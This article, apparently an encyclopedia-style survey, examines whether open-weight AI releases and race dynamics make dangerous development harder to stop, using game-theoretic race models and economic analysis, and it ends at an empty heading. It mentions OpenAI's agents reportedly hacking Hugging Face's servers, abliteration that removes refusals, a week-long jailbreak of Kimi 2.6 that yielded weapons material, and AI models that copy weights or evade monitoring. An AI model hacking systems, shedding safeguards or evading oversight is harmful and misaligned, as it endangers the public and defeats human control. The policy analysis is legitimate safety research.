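# Race dynamics and open releases of AI: how release norms could make dangerous development harder to stop

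## What does it mean to say that release norms ratchet towards loss of control?

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model can run it on its own machines and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download. A release norm is a shared expectation among developers about which models to release, how openly, and after what checks. Some researchers worry that these norms move in only one direction. They think each open release of a powerful model makes the next one easier to justify and pushes rival developers to keep up, so that when a dangerous model comes along, nobody is well placed to stop it. Others think open releases make AI safer, because outsiders can inspect the models and because the technology doesn't end up owned by a few companies.

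### What a developer gives up by publishing a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that fix a model's behaviour by setting how much importance it gives each part of its input. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight language model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Finding good values for a leading model's weights costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the file benefits from that spending and pays only for the computers to run it.

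An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs and can withdraw. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control every conversation you have with the helper, while others let you take it home and do what you like with it.

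AI releases range from fully closed to fully open. At the most closed end, a developer keeps a model for its own staff. Other developers let the public use a model through a website or an app, and let programmers send it requests from their own software. Some also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples to change its behaviour) while the model file stays on the developer's machines. In an open-weight release, the developer lets the public download that file. A few developers also publish the training code and data, as a Swiss consortium did with its Apertus model in 2025. Strictly, only this last kind of release is "open source". Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, and some carry restrictive licences, as Meta's Llama models do.

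Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the public download. Until then, a developer can still update the model's filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a model's host can also limit how many requests people send, spot odd activity and investigate abuse. None of these controls apply to a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harm), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into a program that acts by itself, and share the result. They can do all this without the developer knowing.

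In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and quite possibly would not have known about the use.

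Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model is not hard either. One common method, called abliteration, makes a model stop refusing requests of any kind. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for the word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 entries, though many are presumably variants of the same few models. People also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage.

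Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer can publish a fix for a flaw in a released model but cannot make people who already have copies install it. Anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has every reason not to. Licences offer only limited help. Meta's licence forbade military use of Llama, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that Chinese military researchers used it anyway.

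A developer cannot recall weights it has published, but there are still some limits on their use. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not affect existing copies. A model with trillions of weights needs powerful hardware, so most people who use one will rent it from a company that could monitor them. Keeping a model closed also depends on the developer's security, since a thief who copies the weights can do everything a downloader can. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

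As a result, the work of preventing harm has to happen earlier or somewhere else. For open weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) shifts this work to training and to the rest of society. An earlier framework relied on identity checks for users, limits on a model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it, all of which depend on the developer controlling how users access the model.

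### The ratchet and its six links

A ratchet is a mechanism that moves easily in one direction and only with difficulty in the other. In a cable tie, for example, the strip slides easily through the head, but a small catch digs into its teeth if you pull it back. Economists use the word for public spending that goes up in a crisis and stays up afterwards.

A single open-weight release is an almost perfect ratchet, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. It is much harder to tell whether release *norms* behave this way, because norms consist of what people expect, and people change their minds. OpenAI began in 2015 with a mission to create open-source AI, published GPT-2 in 2019 after first withholding it, kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself, and went back to releasing some open-weight models in 2025, so the norm within one company changed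 in both directions. The irreversibility of a release therefore does not prove that release norms are irreversible, and the argument needs other support.

It gets some from race dynamics, the way competition pushes developers to move faster or take less care than each would choose alone. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Put that together with the irreversibility of weights and the argument runs as follows:

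1. A developer releases a strong model openly.
2. The release becomes the point of comparison for other developers, who can now say that their own model adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists.
3. Rivals feel pressure to go ahead with releases they would have delayed, or to relax their safeguards.
4. Users, firms and governments build on open models, come to depend on them, and defend open release.
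5. A dangerous model comes into view. No developer can remove the danger by stopping alone, and few will stop together.
6. People lose control: AI systems act against human intentions, and nobody can correct or stop them any more.

Writers usually argue for one or two of these links at a time, and several of the links have real cases behind them. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a US export rule that exempted all open-weight models from licensing, along with any closed model weaker than the best open one. As open models improved, the exemption would cover more closed models without any official deciding that those models were safe. The post calls this a ratchet, and it is a fairly pure case of a release becoming the standard for models that other people make. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, chose the exemption deliberately, judging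 that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks".

Firms' dependence on open models is also easy to see. In July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories included chipmakers, cloud providers, investors and start-ups, along with OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed. The letter shows that open release has many supporters, but the argument depends on these firms defending the release of a model they believed to be dangerous, and the letter doesn't show that they would.

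Stopping dangerous development is difficult partly because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can openly release a model after minimal evaluation even if another considers it too dangerous to publish. Zhang writes that British and American government bodies have named restrictions on open release among the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for escalating to them.

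Each link can fail while the others hold. Developers may judge their models on their own merits and ignore what others have published. A rival may not react to an open model that is some months behind its own. Customers may like open models and still accept a halt for the few that could cause a catastrophe, and governments may impose a halt that no company would choose. AI systems may also turn out to be controllable even if everyone publishes everything. A chain like this is less likely to hold than it looks. If each of the last five links had an 80% chance of holding once the one before it had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. The 80% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured it. A broken chain would not mean that the danger had passed, though, because a developer could lose control of a closed model without any open release being involved. Later sections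 examine the links one by one.

### Misuse is a different problem from loss of control

People who argue about open weights often confuse misuse with loss of control. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the model follows their instructions. In loss of control, the AI system itself acts against what people intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and have the opportunity, for example through access to computing power or critical infrastructure. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

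Open release increases the risk of misuse directly, since a criminal with a downloaded model faces no monitoring and can strip out the refusals. Its effect on loss of control is less obvious, and it may even lower that risk. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, another forum post, argues that open weights at a certain level of capability reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Safety researchers outside the companies need to be able to retrain models freely and study their internal workings, and open weights allow both. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. The post acknowledges that open weights also help outside researchers advance AI capabilities, which raises the risk. Someone could consistently believe that a particular release would raise the risk of terrorism and lower the risk of losing control of AI.

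The boundary between misuse and loss of control blurs in places. In 2026 Mindgard spent a week getting Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to ignore its restrictions. The altered model produced material on weapons and assassinations, then generated instructions for an assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. This counts as misuse because a person started it on purpose. But the Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale said that, in theory, such an agent could create a swarm of others, and at that point the person who started it might no longer be in charge. The experiment did not get that far, so this last step is conjecture.

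Most of the published case against open release concerns misuse. Zhang considers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seger and colleagues mention models that copy their own weights or evade monitoring, but call these abilities "more speculative". Even a convincing argument about misuse gives little reason to believe that open releases end in loss of control.

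### How the disagreement took shape

The case for openness is older than the case against it. By 2023, programmers had been sharing source code for about thirty years, with good results, and many AI researchers came from that tradition or from academic science, which has its own publication norms. AI companies had by then split over whether to make their models downloadable. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 only as services, and Google's DeepMind kept Chinchilla private, but Meta published Llama 2 for download that July.

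Seger and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than a dozen other institutions, argued that the comparison with open-source software fails for the most capable models. When volunteers find a bug in open-source software, they can usually fix it, and the fix spreads. Flaws in a model take far more time and money to study, often have no simple fix, and remain in every product built on the model. The researchers granted that openness had so far done much more good than harm by allowing outside scrutiny, speeding up progress and spreading control over AI. But they recommended that developers recognise that some future models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". In the meantime, developers could release models in stages to larger and larger groups, or give researchers and auditors special access. A developer that starts closed can still publish the weights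 later, once society has better defences, whereas published weights can't be recalled.

Özcan and colleagues made the worry about precedent explicit in 2025, when they asked that openness follow from demonstrated safety and not from "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure".

The July 2026 letter makes the fullest public case for open weights. Its signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can fail or be broken into without outsiders noticing, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience is a good example of the last point. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers, the company turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on closed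 models had mistaken the work for an attack and blocked it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay, makes the political case more bluntly, arguing that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". It also admits that open weights end gatekeeping for everyone, including criminals.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote within days that the company had never asked for a ban and regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Anthropic sells closed models, and he was responding in part to accusations that it wanted protection from competitors. Amodei doubted that wide access favours defenders, at least in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He called for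 mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would judge open releases by the results.

It is doubtful that tests can settle whether a model is safe to release. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, who told the House of Commons in Ottawa in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic reported that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Opus 4.6 was a closed model, Anthropic could keep monitoring its use after release.

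## Why would a developer that fears the danger keep going?

The ratchet argument assumes that a developer will respond to a rival's release by hurrying or taking less care, even if it thinks the technology could cause a disaster. Greed or denial could explain this, but neither is necessary. In the standard models of an AI race, even well-informed developers who want to avoid a disaster cut their precautions, because each has reason to worry about what the others will do.

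### A race in which safety costs speed

Most of this work builds on one very simple model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, a short report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race works like this:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, which is a number between 0 and some maximum.
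2. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.

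A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how bad it finds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

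Take two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead in capability L, and the enmity e. The follower starts L behind, so to win it must set its own safety just below s − L. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − L, and that is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

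s × (1 − e) ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L / e.

So the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, or total safety if that exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra.

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5, an even chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, which would also give it 0.1, so it gains nothing by trying. If the lead is only 0.2 and enmity stays at 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and disaster follows three times in four. Lower enmity increases safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can maintain total safety.

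Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss open releases, but their formula can be applied to them. If an open release let the follower close the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, safety in this model would halve, even if the leader's capability and its dislike of the follower stayed the same. This effect depends on the release narrowing the gap between the top two teams, so a release that helped only teams far behind them would not change the winner's safety.

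The model also covers larger fields and teams that know less. With enmity at 1 and capability anywhere from 0 to 2, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

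The effect of information surprised the researchers. Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut its precautions to stay in front. But when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, until nobody gains by trimming further. This ratchet is looser than the one in the argument about release norms, because safety can rise again in the model if the lead widens or the enmity decreases. The model is also very simple. The teams choose their precautions once, there is a single finish line, and there are no customers, so it can't show how free open AI models might reduce a leader's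 revenue.

Even so, the model shows that racing can hurt the racers themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) turns the model's results into an expected payoff for each team. That payoff is about 0.29 for each of the two fully informed teams in the table, but it would be 0.5 if both could commit to total safety. Both would accept such a deal, but neither could count on the other to keep it.

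### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of testing and safety work, and delaying a release when necessary. Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else.

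How hard it is for a developer to stop depends on the payoffs. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the hard case. Suppose building them costs a country 1, and a country that has them when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. Whatever the rival does, a country is 1 better off if it builds. So both build, and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had.

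Here is the same kind of game for two AI developers, with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is yours and the second is your rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You are careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You rush** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

You do better by rushing whether your rival rushes or is careful, and the same is true for your rival. So you both rush and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each if you had both been careful.

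Cooperation is easier to sustain in a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You are careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You rush** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that being careful together now beats rushing alone. You want to be careful if you expect your rival to be, but you do better by rushing if you expect your rival to rush. Two developers who would both prefer to be careful can therefore still end up racing because they don't trust each other.

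Askell and colleagues give a general rule. Let p be the probability you assign to your rival being careful. You should be careful if

p × (payoff when both are careful) + (1 − p) × (payoff when only you are careful)

is greater than

p × (payoff when only you rush) + (1 − p) × (payoff when both rush).

In the stag hunt above, this holds whenever p is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma it never holds, so trust alone doesn't help and the payoffs have to change.

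Under the rule, care becomes more attractive when developers trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, lose less from being the only careful one, gain less from being the only one to rush, or lose more if everybody rushes. A close race makes care less attractive because it raises the reward for rushing alone, which fits what Armstrong and colleagues found about narrow leads.

The drug industry also rewards speed, but drug companies generally don't keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Askell and colleagues attribute this mostly to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which make unsafe products expensive to sell. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

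There is also reason for optimism, because developers deal with each other repeatedly and can reward care and punish rushing. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues also admit that their whole analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. In many markets, companies that enter second do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research.

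They offer a way of thinking about the problem but do not measure any real developer's payoffs, so we can't tell from their work which table describes the AI industry. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere threat of antitrust action may also discourage companies from working together on safety, even where the law would allow it.

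### Races that go on for years

Real developers can watch each other and speed up or slow down in response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after several company leaders called for a slower pace that September. Two firms each choose a speed of development, from zero to a maximum, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's top speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

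Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, the leading firm holds back and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, much as in a stag hunt. Restraint is easier to sustain when progress on safety is faster and when firms care more about future profits.

The risk of disaster has to be surprisingly large before firms gain from restraint. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and 10% a year if both keep to the safety threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's equations, the firms do better by holding back together only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 10% a year. Below that, the extra growth is worth more to them than the business they might lose. Most people would find a 9% annual chance of catastrophe intolerable, but these firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg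 and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to hold back.

Their result on information is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. When firms can hide their newest systems for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the older model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to what they see. Real developers can react, so the newer result seems the better guide, at least for a race that lasts years.

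In another model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers avoid a cost that safe ones pay, and they move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about unsafe developers and stop using their products, which wipes out the developers' earnings for the round. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes towards speed. This agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues usually found when there were more competitors.

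### Paying people to race

All of this is theory, and people may not behave like the teams in a model. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other person.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing what the other would pick. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

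But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the 60% and 90% groups. The results did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before the experiment: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

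Players in the 90% group had a reason to take some risk, even though both would do badly if neither held back. Under the game's rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe only about 7. But in a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback. Armstrong's follower does much the same when it reduces its precautions just enough to get ahead. The 10% group hardly faced a dilemma, since two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

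The rival's previous move mattered more than the size of the risk. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

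The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both had played Safe, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when players' opening moves were excluded (p = 0.113). The experiment also left out the most worrying feature of AI races, the risk of a disaster that someone else causes, because a setback hurt only the winner.

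In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game, and also ran races with three to five players. The models did not share a strategy, and adding players did not make them steadily more or less reckless. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race, and some changed their choices when the researchers presented the game differently. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave.

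### The winner bears the disaster too

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks, doubts that racing is in anyone's interest. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that a machine that destroys everyone, including its makers, is of no use to them. Nobody needs a treaty to stop people eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. People have also held back from technologies with obvious uses. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, for example, even though Grace thinks genetic modification could make them more competitive.

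In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob, another member of the crowd, might sprint anyway, and they can sprint more carefully than Bob. A country can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

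Grace (2026) adds in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people often confuse racing with having a good reason to race. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The hurry shows that everyone wants a horse, but not whether the horses are full of treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless.

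Grace's objection does not refute Armstrong's model, which already assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the winner. The teams still cut precautions because they also hate to lose. In the model's terms, Grace is arguing that enmity should be low because losing to a rival is far less bad than a disaster. Low enmity makes the race much safer when one team has a clear lead, but it doesn't help when two teams are exactly level, because the smallest cut in precautions then wins the race.

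*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. If catastrophe is bad enough, both pause out of self-interest alone. If it is somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to, as in a stag hunt. When one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. When the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

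Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a mutual pause is limited now but growing as more people see the danger. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The researchers' model shows that a selfish country need not race, but whether a real country should race depends on how much it could lose, which nobody knows.

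Whether a developer keeps going also depends on how much danger it would remove by stopping alone. Suppose it values a safe win of its own at 1 and a rival's safe win at 0.5. If both race, the developer has an even chance of winning, and there is a 15% chance of disaster. If it stops, the rival wins, with a 10% chance of disaster. On these invented figures, stopping is better for the developer only if a disaster is at least 3.75 times as bad as its own safe win is good. Someone who expects to die in the disaster might well think it is that bad. But if the rival would be just as reckless on its own, the risk stays at 15%, and stopping is worse for the developer however bad the disaster would be.

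That second case is close to a reply that Grace takes from the blogger Scott Alexander: if careful developers slow down, careless ones will reach powerful AI first and decide everyone's fate. An open release could plausibly strengthen this reply, since stopping removes less of the danger once others have copies of a powerful model. Grace answers that people can talk, make commitments, check that others keep them and lobby governments for rules. If each developer's incentives lead to ruin, she argues, they should all look for a way to escape that situation.

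A different reply is that developers only decide whether to build a model slightly better than the last one, and so far that has usually benefited them. Nobody knows which step will be the dangerous one, so nobody faces a clear choice about whether to build the fatal machine. The developer most likely to take that step is whichever one worries least. Grace accepts that people might build a ruinous AI by mistake, or because the fame and money arrive long before the harm does. Better evidence could change the minds of developers who are racing because they misjudge the danger, but those in a true prisoner's dilemma already understand it and would need an enforceable agreement.

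## Do open releases speed up the race or slow it down?

People who say that open releases speed up the race may mean that developers improve their best models sooner, or that more developers end up close together at the front. One can happen without the other. For example, a free model that makes AI less profitable could reduce the leaders' spending while helping everyone behind them catch up. A smaller gap matters for safety even if the leaders do spend less, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead makes developers cut their precautions.

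### A free rival limits what a closed model can earn

The argument that open releases slow the race is financial. Jessica Taylor's LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (2024) starts from the idea that customers who can get an open model for free will pay for a closed one only to the extent that it is better.

Let f(x) be what a model that cost x to train is worth to a customer per day. Suppose the best open model cost x and a company's closed model cost more, y. The company can then charge up to f(y) − f(x) per day, so its revenue from n customers over m days is

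n × m × (f(y) − f(x)).

A better open model increases f(x), so the closed model earns less. If the company replaces its model with a stronger one that costs z, its revenue rises by n × m × (f(z) − f(y)), which doesn't depend on f(x). So an open model weaker than the company's current one reduces the company's revenue without changing the reward for upgrading.

The reward does change if the company expects an open model to overtake its current one. For example, suppose that over ten days the open model is worth 2 a day to a single customer, the current closed model 4, and the upgraded closed model 7.

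| | Company keeps its model | Company upgrades | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new open model | 10 × (4 − 2) = 20 | 10 × (7 − 2) = 50 | 30 |
| Open model worth 5 arrives after day 5 | 5 × (4 − 2) + 0 = 10 | 5 × (7 − 2) + 5 × (7 − 5) = 35 | 25 |

If the upgrade costs 27 to train, the company does the training in the first case but not in the second. Taylor concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

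The same arithmetic shows that this effect is limited. If the company could also train a cheaper upgrade worth 5, that upgrade would earn 30 if no open model arrived and 15 if one did. The upgrade worth 7 would earn 20 more in either case. The open release may persuade a company to give up, but a company that stays in the business has no reason to choose the cheaper upgrade. A company that doesn't upgrade earns nothing after day 5, which may frighten its managers more than a slightly lower return on the upgrade.

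Taylor ignores the cost of running a model, which is high for large open models. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, runs well only on Nvidia racks that cost $4 million to $6 million each. An average task on Moonshot's own service cost about $0.94, similar to OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* (2026). A closed developer competing with such a model can charge for the difference in quality and for the running costs its customers avoid.

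Customers also differ more than Taylor assumes. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. That figure compares different models, and expensive ones tend to be better, so it may understate how much use rises when a good model becomes cheap. The study also found that customers paid for closed models when a task was valuable and used cheap open ones in bulk. By June 2026 many firms were sending routine work to open models and saving closed ones for hard problems. The start-up Detail, for example, had moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese open-weight family, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

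So open releases seem to reduce closed developers' revenue most for routine work and least at the frontier, where the danger is supposed to come from. If anything, this could push closed developers towards the frontier, because they can still charge a premium there.

### Why companies give models away

Companies often publish models to compete, but Taylor takes the open model's arrival as given. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could.

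Giving a model away usually costs money at first. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. Their explanation for why developers release models anyway is that they learn from what others build on a model and use the lessons in the next one.

Openness is more attractive to companies that are behind. In the economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), the further a firm's model is ahead of the open alternatives, the less the firm gains from publishing it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a firm might also hold back when a rival is coming, because the tools and information that help customers adapt its model can help them switch to the rival's. Meta published its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable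 weights. A company that uses free models to catch up may stop publishing once it has caught up, which would ease the downward pressure on its rivals' revenue just as the race became closest.

### Reasons to race other than revenue

Taylor lists several factors the model leaves out, including prestige, recruitment and the help that open models give to people training closed ones. Each could speed up the race.

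The help with training matters most. A company or government that is far behind may decide that catching up is hopeless and spend its money on something else. If somebody then publishes a strong model, the trailing group's researchers can study the weights and start from there, and a larger budget looks worthwhile. This has already happened on a small scale. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding assistant, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 agent ran on top of Kimi 2.5 (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*).

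The case that open releases speed up the race is stronger for countries than for companies. An open model makes it easier for a company to train its own model but reduces the profit from doing so, so the net effect is unclear. A government cares less about profit. It may believe that the first country to gain a large enough lead will win a military or economic contest outright. If so, lost sales would do little to discourage it, and an open model that helped it catch up would make winning look possible.

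Prestige can also make developers hurry. Suppose Alice has the best open model and would like AI progress to slow down, but she likes being first. When Bob publishes a better model, she releases her next one early. A careful closed developer could react similarly. If it dislikes advancing the frontier and is content to stay just ahead of the best open model, each better open model makes it willing to release something stronger. This happens only if its reluctance grows faster than its lead. If the two grow in proportion, the reluctance just scales down the rewards in Taylor's model, and the conclusion still holds.

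Even where the money does run out, developers may be slow to notice. Founders of AI companies tend to be unusually confident of success, so they may respond to a strong free rival by working harder to stay ahead, long before falling profits slow them down.

Security and open releases also affect how much winning is worth. If a rival country can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner won't stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Stronger security makes the lead last, which gives both sides more reason to race. Publishing the best model's weights would weaken that incentive, because the leader would be sharing its advantage with everyone. The added incentive to race is only a possible side effect of security, which nobody has measured, and it is hardly a reason to leave weights unprotected.

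*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the extreme case of a shared prize, in which every lab immediately publishes every finding about AI capabilities. The labs then advance together, and each has the same chance of winning whatever it contributes, so there is no contest. In an example with three labs, the share of effort going into research can fall to 0.06%, the level the labs would choose if they coordinated. If the contest were removed but findings stayed private, the share would be 0.33%. However, a lab that keeps some research to itself has a reason to speed up again. Real open releases fall far short of this full sharing, because a company can publish a finished model while developing the next one in private.

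### Bostrom on openness and the option to pause

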